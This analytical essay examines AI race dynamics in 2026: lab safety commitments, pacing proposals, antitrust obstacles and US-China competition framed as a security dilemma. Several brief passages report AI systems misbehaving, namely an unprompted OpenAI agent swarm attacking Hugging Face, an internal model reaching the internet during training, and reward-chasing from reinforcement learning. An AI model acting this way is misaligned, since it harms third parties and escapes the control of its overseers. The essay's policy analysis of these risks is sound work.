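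Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to contain a clause much like OpenAI's, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to the danger if a rival had already created it. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards were not ready. According to TIME, the company promised instead to delay development if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

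OpenAI's clause limits how far its standards can fall but still ties them to those of the least careful serious competitor. Anthropic's 2026 promise depends on its position in the race. A leader that has room to slow down does so, while a follower carries on, much as in the model by Roussel and colleagues when the gap is large. But if nobody can be sure who is ahead, every company can decide that such a promise does not yet apply to it.

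Competition may already have weakened safety work. Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, has pointed to shorter testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine a new model, whereas one tester had six months with GPT-4. A company afraid of falling behind would probably shorten testing, but so would one that only wanted to sell its product sooner.

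### The call to slow down

By mid-2026 the companies' own staff were saying that competition made it hard for any one company to slow down. In July more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes a July statement that there was "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

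On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for pacing, or limiting how fast AI improves so that safety work can keep up. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

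The plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. That step exposes a company to scrutiny but need not slow it down much. Amodei left the limits on speed to the second step and argued that coordination would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." So even Anthropic, which called for a slowdown, did not promise in September to slow down by itself.

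Altman, Hassabis and Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, all said they agreed the same day. Altman replied more fully a few days later, as The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports. He accepted that pacing meant going more slowly than OpenAI could, and thought it was well worth it. He said the older safety frameworks had focused on releasing finished models, but the danger could now arise during development. OpenAI had therefore started writing a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any large training run likely to make a model much more capable.

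Altman saw two ways AI could go catastrophically wrong. People could lose control of it, or one person, company or country could use it to dominate everyone else. Altman and Musk had seen the second danger in Google in 2015, but OpenAI was now one of the companies that others might fear.

On 20 September one of OpenAI's internal models connected to the internet during training because network filters had failed. According to Infobae, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models and resumed training 11 days later. But competition continued, and on 22 September OpenAI and Anthropic both released models that were cheaper than their predecessors.

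### The antitrust obstacle

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the plaintiffs argued that rival companies have no legal right to settle between them that competing has become too risky.

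The plaintiffs' lead lawyer said that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs did not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman thought companies could begin without one. Both may be right. A company can publish a safety case or admit evaluators without making any agreement with its competitors, but a shared limit on how fast companies improve their products is much closer to what antitrust law forbids.

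Governments can sign a treaty to limit their weapons without breaking antitrust law, but companies that agree to limit AI development may have to convince a court that their restraint protects the public. This is because antitrust law assumes that customers benefit when rivals don't trust one another enough to hold back. The "AI cartel" that Vaynman and Volpe proposed would therefore need governments to take part, or at least permit it.

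### Two proposals in November

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers track progress by comparing their models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower scores are better. On OpenAI's scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at around 0.7 but didn't know what they would be.

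He proposed that developers agree on a first limit and not pass it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a better way to monitor a model's reasoning. Publishing OpenAI's scores showed competitors where the company stood, but he considered shared safety measures more urgent.

On 30 November Amodei published the sequel to his essay, with five principles for American legislation:

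- Companies assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations test the models.
- Evaluators work inside every frontier company.
- A company waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.
- Companies meet safety thresholds before they advance further.

This time Anthropic also slowed some of its own work, postponing the start of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay, that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment.

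About five hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and said these limits could rise as safety improves. They said OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, and that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* quotes their argument that shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind. They proposed perplexity as the most promising measure, but did not specify a number, a deadline or who would judge compliance.

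On 4 December, Kaplan replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), welcoming OpenAI's openness and publishing Anthropic's own figures in return. But Kaplan thought perplexity unsuitable as the sole basis for a limit because it reflects only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning, a later stage, rewards the model for completing tasks and can make it far more capable without changing its perplexity. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models.

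| Model | Pretraining score (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | about 0.904 | 127 |
| **o1** | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | 0.902 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.9 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase rewards in harmful ways. He preferred to combine checks, including tests of finished models, evaluators inside companies and a waiting period.

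The exchange of figures is a small example of one rival taking a risk and another responding in kind. Both companies gave up some secrecy. A shared limit would be harder to agree on, partly because any single measure would restrict some companies sooner than others.

### Who can afford to slow first

Anthropic's delay is consistent with the idea that a leader needs less trust to slow down. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and lost much of a several-month lead by doing so. OpenAI paused after a failure in its own systems, then stressed what it had given up by pausing and asked for common rules. But which company leads depends on the measure, and OpenAI also has powerful unreleased models.

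The voluntary steps are also small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that postponing one training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. The 14-day wait would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay it by about two months if it applied to every improvement from January 2027. These estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that Anthropic slows down voluntarily when it risks little and wants a law for steps that would put it at more risk.

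A company that feared for its survival would behave this way. So would one that wanted to look responsible at little cost.

### Commerce or caution

Infobae interprets the proposals as commercially motivated. The companies themselves say they would lose customers if they slowed down alone, but not if they all slowed down together, and an industry with such large expenses might welcome a slower pace.

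Suppose two companies each earn 8 if both race and 10 if both slow down and spend less. A company that slows alone earns 3, and one that races alone earns 12. They are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each would ask for a common limit and then break it if nobody was checking. If the danger of racing reduced the payoff for racing alone to 9, they would be in a trust dilemma. Each would still ask for the limit, but would keep to it as long as it expected the other to. An observer therefore can't tell from a public call for shared limits which game the companies are playing, or whether they care about anything besides profit.

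Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* treats Anthropic's six-week delay as marketing. Amodei announced it 11 days after the company's shares began trading, although the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, as a risk to investors. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date, and the company decides when the work is good enough to resume. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the news, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

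Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Marketing also does not easily explain why Anthropic held Mythos back for four months, a decision Amodei defended only long afterwards. Commercial and safety motives probably coexist. On 3 December, three days after the call for limits on superintelligence, Brockman told OpenAI's staff that revenue was becoming the company's "north star", according to a Bloomberg report that Infobae cites.

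### The five conditions

The model's first condition is that no authority can enforce restraint. The Commerce Secretary's licensing order for Mythos 5 showed that this does not hold for American companies. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* reports that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attacks, and that the governor has proposed letting the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model and cap the computing power that companies use for automated AI research. The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

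The proposals in California and Congress are not yet law, and the commitment that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September is not binding. Companies also help shape the law. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives back Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry. American companies are in something like anarchy because governments have not used their power, and some of those companies have helped to keep it that way. American law also has little power over Chinese developers, which is why Amodei thinks the American lead over China limits how far companies can slow down.

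The second condition is that the rivals mainly want security. The founders' emails suggest that fear was a strong motive in 2015. By 2026 the same companies had shareholders, revenue targets and large contracts, which would push them to race even if every competitor were careful.

The third condition is that one company's AI can threaten other companies. It can, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, but mostly through accident or misuse. Building a rival model would not have protected Hugging Face, and an AI that escapes control also endangers its own developer. In ordinary competition, a better model threatens only a rival's income.

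The fourth condition, uncertainty about intentions, clearly exists. OpenAI says it does not know its rivals' standards, and outside evaluators can only partly fill the gap. METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative because that evidence could speed up other developers. This is a commercial form of the "dead zone" that Vaynman and Volpe described, with the improvement that a third party saw the evidence withheld from rivals.

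The fifth condition is that being behind harms one side more and drives what that side does. Companies differ in how badly they would suffer, and OpenAI's founders built AI because they feared a much larger leader. There is weaker evidence that such fear still drives companies that are behind. The companies that now describe the pressure most openly are at or near the front, and a company that has fallen behind can sell itself to a rival or leave the race, an option that a frightened state usually lacks.

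## How the United States and China have reacted to each other

Unlike companies, the American and Chinese governments plainly meet Herz's starting condition, but the claim about unequal vulnerability also requires one country to be clearly behind the other. China's models are a few months behind American ones, but China is much further behind in chips and money.

### How large the lead is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months. Those figures run to the end of 2025. Estimates for 2026 vary widely:

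- about eight months in the spring, according to CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, which examined DeepSeek V4 Pro
- four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to British government research that NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* describes
- 2.7 per cent in March, according to Stanford University's AI Index, which Business Today (2026) quotes as saying that the gap has "effectively closed"
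- 3 per cent in October, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis covered in Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*
- perhaps nine months before long, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November
- 93 days on 3 December for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

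How far Chinese models appear to lag American ones depends on which questions a test asks. DeepSeek's own results implied that V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI added tests with unpublished questions, which developers cannot train on. V4 Pro came within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on each of three mathematics tests, but scored 46 per cent against 79 on a private test of abstract reasoning, and 44 against 78 on a private programming test. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks for models that anyone can download, the best of which are mostly Chinese. These open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

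Easy tests also hide differences between models. On CAISI's scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, so its odds were about 14 times as high. The table shows the effect on tasks of different difficulty.

| V4 Pro's chance of solving the task | GPT-5.5's chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 51 points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
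| 97% | 99.8% | 3 points |

Stanford's 2.7 per cent comes from Arena, a site that rates models by which of two answers people prefer. The rating scale has no natural zero, so a percentage of it means little.

Measuring the gap in months can also mislead, because the frontier does not advance at a steady speed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, had cyber abilities similar to those of an American model from February, only four months earlier. But Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in between, and Mythos scored 57 per cent on a test of writing exploits, while GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put another Chinese model about six months behind, and noted that the gap had shrunk in months but that each month now contained more progress.

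Rankings also change with each release. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By late November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the best American model 65 points and the best Chinese model 47, though it had changed its tests.

For a government worried about attack, cyber ability matters more than general rankings. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in the simulated 32-step attack that Mythos was the first to finish, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In 41 exploit-writing tasks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts,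 so China has some offensive cyber ability, but it is further behind in this area than talk of a 3 per cent gap suggests.

The two countries are more clearly unequal in the computing power and money that go into their models. The United States has 74 per cent of the world's compute, according to a White House report cited in Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026). Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). These investment figures exaggerate the difference in total spending because they leave out Chinese state funding.

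This makes China a poor test of the claim, because either hope of winning or fear could lead it to work hard on AI. Its models are close enough to the best ones that a developer hoping to win would keep trying, and its chip shortage is severe enough that a frightened government would too.

### Moves and replies

Most official moves between Washington and Beijing have been attempts to hold the rival back or to exploit what it needs, unlike a textbook arms race, in which one side builds and the other builds in return.

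| Date | Move | Stated reason | Does it match capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **October 2022** | The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China | To keep them from China's military | No, it holds the rival back |
| **July 2023** | China announces export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use | National security | No, it exploits dependence |
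| **October 2023** | The United States bans chips that Nvidia had adapted to the first rules | To close a loophole | No, it holds the rival back |
| **December 2024** | The United States tightens its chip controls. A day later China bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers | National security, on both sides | No |
| **January 2025** | DeepSeek releases its R1 model | A company's product, not an official reply | Yes |
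| **July 2025** | The United States again allows sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, which it had stopped in April. Chinese regulators question the chip's security | Washington wants Chinese developers to keep using American technology. Beijing fears hidden access | No |
| **October 2025** | China extends its controls on rare earths, then suspends the extension in a truce | National security | No, it exploits dependence |
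| **December 2025** | President Trump agrees to sales of the stronger H200 chip, with a 25 per cent cut for the government | American jobs and America's lead in AI | No, it loosens a restriction |
| **July 2026** | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 | A company's product | Yes |
| **September 2026** | American security agencies accuse Chinese developers of copying American models | To protect American technology | No |
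| **October 2026** | China drafts export controls on AI technology | To prevent misuse, among other aims | No, it keeps technology from others |

The December 2024 exchange looks most like action and reaction, because China responded in kind within a day. The October 2025 exchange shows that a follower can win a concession without catching up. Within weeks, the United States agreed to suspend a rule that extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China could not match American chips, but it depended less than the United States did on the trade in rare earths.

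### Chips and self-reliance

The first American controls limited the speed of a chip's connections to other chips as well as its computing power. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip with slower connections, and sold many to China before the United States closed the loophole a year later. In an interview with ChinaTalk soon after R1 appeared, Amodei said that Anthropic had noticed early on that developers could work around the slow connections when training models.

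Amodei cited an estimate that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips, including around 10,000 H100s, which it must have obtained by smuggling or through intermediaries. He had never expected the export controls to stop purchases of that size. He thought they were meant to stop a Chinese company from getting a million chips.

Critics of the controls warn that they push China to make its own chips. Anthropic argues in its paper that Beijing began its big semiconductor programmes years before the controls, and that China's chipmakers are still falling further behind. The dates are evidence that American restrictions did not create the Chinese effort, but the controls probably gave private Chinese companies a reason to join it. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, according to Tom's Hardware, and would have had little reason to do so if it could freely buy Nvidia's better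 chips.

Amodei thought China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but he favoured controls because he expected the decisive period to fall between 2026 and 2030. That reasoning is alarming to Beijing because it means the leading country intends China to be weakest in the years it considers most important.

Many Chinese developers have responded to the shortage with what DW describes as a strategy of releasing dozens of open models built on "good enough" technology. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2025, according to figures that Kumari cites. By one firm's data, some Chinese models can handle about three-quarters of the engineering tasks it tracks, at a fifth of the cost of American models. A developer that mainly wanted protection from American cyberattacks would have little use for downloads in other countries,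 so this part of the Chinese effort looks more like a bid for customers and influence.

### Two Chinese models that alarmed Washington

DeepSeek's R1 arrived four months after o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Nvidia's shares fell almost 20 per cent within days, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025). Amodei thought people were overreacting. In his view, R1's cost was about in line with the existing trend, and the only real news was that a Chinese company had joined the handful of firms able to build such models. Even so, he concluded that export controls had become more important.

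The reaction to Kimi K3 in July 2026 followed the same course. American officials and executives had been reassured by estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that this lead might be gone. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that the model showed the United States could not risk slowing down with too much regulation. The British and American tests that found Kimi K3 far behind in cyber capability came out a week after its release. A leader that reacts to the launch rather than the later tests will tend to overestimate the follower, as American officials did with the Soviet Union during the missile gap.

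The two cases differ from the missile gap in that the Soviet Union boasted to hide its weakness, whereas DeepSeek and Moonshot gave away models that anyone could test. Benchmark scores spread faster than careful evaluations, however, which weakened the reassurance that such openness should give a rival. People in both countries also have reasons to emphasise how small the gap is. Opponents of American regulation cite it to argue against slowing down, and the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), reported the 3 per cent figure as a record low.

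### The quarrel over distillation

On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cyber security agency CISA, said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation. The Decoder reported that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models.

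According to Anthropic's paper, developers open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect an American model's answers. Anthropic calls this industrial espionage. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, explains their progress. Mowshowitz thinks distillation clearly helped Kimi K3 but was far from the only reason for its progress, since the model was also much larger than its predecessors.

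Fear may not be the follower's only reason to build, because distillation saves a company money and time whether or not anyone feels threatened. Distillation works only while the leader keeps improving its models and selling access to them. It also gives the leader a reason to cut off that access, which would leave the follower more vulnerable than before.

By November the United States had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in other Asian countries, which was another way round the controls, and American developers had strengthened their defences against distillation. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, allegedly delayed releases because it had less access to chips. If the gap widens to nine months, the leader's restrictions may be as much the cause as its research. A wider gap would be a useful test of the theory, because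 a follower driven by fear should then try harder, while one driven by the hope of winning should start to lose interest.

China released its own draft export controls on 16 October. They cover 23 technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that is already public would be exempt, and the commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The draft suggests that Beijing now sees Chinese AI as worth guarding, since a government that saw itself only as the weaker party would have little reason to restrict what others can learn from it.

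### The dilemma as Chinese scholars see it

*Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao, 2025) applies Herz's idea to the AI rivalry. Xiao Qian, who writes for a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, finds that its main elements are present: no binding treaty governs AI, each government suspects the other, and both take competitive measures in the name of protection that make neither safer.

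In Xiao's account, China's rapid growth, its industrial plan "Made in China 2025" and its investment in infrastructure abroad made American officials fear for their country's global leadership. The United States then tightened export controls, screened foreign investment and blacklisted Chinese firms. Washington justified these steps on grounds of national security, but China saw them as an effort to contain it and deny its legitimate right to technological progress.

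Xiao fairly describes how two governments can read the same measure differently, but is less even-handed about their conduct. Xiao lists American restrictions at length and does not mention China's controls on minerals or its military's use of AI. The argument does not depend on China being behind, so it supports the ordinary security dilemma more than the claim about unequal vulnerability.

Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, comes closer to that claim. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, China feared that it was losing ground in the technological and strategic competition. It also feared for its ideology and regime security. The government responded by regulating generative AI at home while building up Chinese capabilities. DeepSeek's success then caused anxiety in the United States and intensified the race.

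Zeng's sequence resembles a spiral, with alarm on one side followed by alarm on the other. Its starting point fits less well, because OpenAI did not release a chatbot to protect the United States from China. Each government was alarmed by a product that a private company had built mostly for reasons other than national security.

China has reason to build AI faster because it fears falling behind, but it also has reason to control what models may say because it fears for the regime, and those controls burden the companies that build the models. A country that is both behind and vulnerable may therefore slow its own developers, a response that none of the formal models includes.

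Krickovic (2016), in *Catalyzing conflict*, described this kind of insecurity before generative AI existed. Governments that lack legitimacy at home see foreign interference that exploits their domestic weaknesses, real or imagined, as a threat to their survival. When a powerful state such as China or Russia defends itself, others see the defence as a threat and respond. A chatbot that answers political questions freely can worry a government that relies on censorship, even if nobody designed it as a weapon. It would still worry China's government if China had the better models.

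### The dilemma as Americans see it

Anthropic's May 2026 paper is also motivated by fear. It argues that AI could let authoritarian governments repress people without relying on human enforcers, and that Chinese strategists see AI as a way to catch up with the American military and then surpass it. According to the paper, China's army already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles. Anthropic also worries that a neck-and-neck race would push companies in both countries to release AI systems with less testing, as in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues.

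It describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has closed the gaps in its chip controls and stopped distillation. Its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and this lead deters aggression. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts them to use faster than the United States does, and its hackers reach deeper into critical infrastructure around the world.

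The paper describes a scenario in which a Chinese laboratory built something like Mythos first. Beijing could then have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone else had such a model. This fear is reasonable, and China was in the same vulnerable position when Anthropic announced Mythos in April. The paper quotes a Chinese analyst who said that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. But it treats the remark as a sign of how fast AI is advancing and does not discuss what a government that felt this way would do next. Butterfield's complaint about leaders who cannot feel the fear others have of them applies here.

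Anthropic believes that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. This makes sense for the leader. Amodei told ChinaTalk that with a two-year lead, the United States might spend six months making its systems safe, while evenly matched rivals in a "Hobbesian international anarchy" would both keep pushing ahead. But a longer American lead would usually raise China's trust threshold, making China less willing to hold back.

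President Trump put the point more bluntly in September, when he opposed calls to slow AI down and said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins." In early November, Reuters reported that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management but that his government opposed any robust regulation. His tone about the dangers softened over those weeks, but he still judged restraint by its effect on the American position. These statements could reflect fear of China, a simple wish to win, or both.

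### Pacing as Beijing might read it

Beijing would see the American proposals to pace AI differently. To protect the lead that gives American companies room to slow down, Amodei wants tighter limits on chips and chipmaking machines, an end to smuggling and the remote use of foreign data centres, and better protection against theft. Kumari reports that Amodei expects these measures to widen the lead over the next three to five years.

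Under the plan, American developers would slow down by choice, while Chinese developers would slow down because they could not get chips. An official in Beijing who shared Xiao's view would see the chip controls as containment and have little reason to be reassured by the American slowdown. In Washington's view, the slowdown depends on the controls, because they make it safe.

Suppose that the United States is six months ahead, that the controls would widen this to 18 months, and that American companies would then spend six of those months on safety. China would still be 12 months behind, twice as far as before, in exchange for an American pause that it could not enforce.

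## Whether fear or something else drives the race

The disputes over chips and distillation are consistent with a follower acting out of fear, but also with one acting out of ambition, a company looking for customers, or an imitator that copies whatever the leader releases. Reassurance might calm a frightened follower, but an ambitious one could take advantage of it, and it would have little effect on the company or the imitator.

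### Glaser's test

In *Fear Factor*, Glaser warns that many states are mixed, motivated by both insecurity and greed. Behaviour alone does not distinguish insecure states from greedy ones, because an insecure state may also conquer a neighbour to protect itself. Glaser offers no checklist for telling them apart, but the differences in motive lead to two questions.

| Type of state | Would it still push for more if it were sure its rival only wanted security? | Would it push harder if it felt less safe? |
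|---|---|---|
| **Insecure** | No | Yes |
| **Greedy and secure** | Yes | No |
| **Mixed** | Yes | Yes |

Both questions are about how a state would react if its safety changed, so its behaviour at a single moment cannot answer them. Governments often look instead at whether a rival has more military capability than it needs. When the Obama administration moved forces to East Asia in response to China's growing military, Beijing thought the American forces already there were enough for their stated purposes, so it took the addition as a sign of hostility. This evidence is even weaker for AI, because there is no agreement on how much capability is enough.

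Better evidence would come from what the follower builds and when. A frightened government would spend on repairing its own software and protecting its nuclear forces, and would speed up after the leader gained a threatening capability. An ambitious one would keep building after it was safe. A profit-seeking company would follow its customers, and an imitator would follow the leader's releases a few months later. China's record contains some of each. Its security companies and universities mobilised after Mythos, which suggests fear, but they built offensive tools as well as defensive ones. Its developers also gave away models to win users abroad, which suggests commerce.

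### A bid for dominance

If China wants to dominate, American restraint would give it an opening. The standard prescription would then be the one Glaser gives for dealing with greedy states: strengthen the military, show resolve and weaken the rival's economy.

The Chinese government announced in 2017 that it aimed to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Amodei warned in his September essay that Chinese projects would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones, if they took the lead without losing control of their AI. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States needs strong defences but thinks this argument skips several steps. Drones also require factories, minerals, energy and trained units, and a lead in AI models matters only if it changes what one country can do to the other.

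The plainest official talk of dominance comes from the United States, which leads the race. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* quotes an executive order from the start of President Trump's second term on the need to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." In May 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told senators that the United States led by 6 to 12 months and might be able to extend that lead, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Anyone who takes the 2017 plan as proof that China is greedy should conclude the same about the United States from these statements.

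Wanting to be ahead does not rule out fear, since a frightened country wants that too. Talk of "dominance" is also unreliable evidence of motive, because the word sometimes means market share. David Sacks, for example, has defined winning as 80 per cent of the world using American technology.

Taiwan is a harder case. Glaser thinks the United States and China have little reason to fear for their homelands, since both are large, separated by an ocean and armed with nuclear forces that could survive an attack. But Beijing regards unification with Taiwan as a matter of its own security, while Washington opposes achieving it by force. Whether China counts as greedy there depends on whose view of the island one accepts. Even purely defensive weapons in Taiwan alarm Beijing, because they might encourage the island to declare independence. Deterrence could therefore be necessary over Taiwan even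 if fear drives most of the competition in AI.

### Two countries in different races

Another explanation is that each country is mainly pursuing economic growth, and that the countries are running different races. Kahl and Mitre count five races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*.

| Race | Where the two countries stand, according to Kahl and Mitre |
|---|---|
| **Innovation, including AGI** | The United States has a narrow and fragile lead |
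| **Use by the armed forces and intelligence agencies** | American agencies are slow to adopt new models, while China can turn commercial technology to military use more easily |
| **Use across the economy** | The United States excels in software, China in manufacturing and robots |
| **Supplying the rest of the world** | The United States concentrates on wealthy partners, while China offers subsidised, "good enough" systems to poorer countries |
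| **The race to the bottom on safety** | Both are tempted to cut corners, and neither should want to win |

Kahl later predicted in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that each country might end up leading in different parts of AI, with neither winning outright.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives a historical reason to care about the third race. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that countries have gained more from spreading general-purpose technologies through the whole economy than from inventing them first. The United States overtook Britain partly because it was better at spreading new machinery across its industries. If AI follows this pattern, being a few months behind at the frontier leaves China less vulnerable than many Americans assume. Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading technologies than at inventing them, which would give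 Beijing a reason to concentrate on adoption regardless of what American companies do.

China's official plans do concentrate on adoption. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, from spring 2026, notes that the AI+ Initiative, the main national blueprint, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. For general AI, the Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths". China's top planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government had made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one place, as a state project to build AGI would probably require.

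Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, drew the same conclusion in The Wire China in 2025. They found that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close and thought current methods probably could not reach it. Some leading Chinese scientists think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

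The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, however, have all said they want to build AGI. Their companies have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the spring, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Amazon, Google and Meta together invested $257 billion in a single year, according to CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*. But the Chinese companies' low spending could reflect a shortage of chips and money as much as a lack of interest.

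This evidence suggests that some Chinese companies were trying to build AGI and the Chinese state was not. Most of the evidence predates Beijing's reaction to Mythos. The government has since treated American models as a security threat and drafted controls on its own AI exports. Neither step shows that it now wants AGI, but its earlier plans are an increasingly poor guide to what it will do next.

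If the Chinese state is not racing to AGI, the claim that a follower builds hard even when far behind is too broad. It might hold for cyber defence, where Beijing has an obvious reason to feel exposed, but not for AGI.

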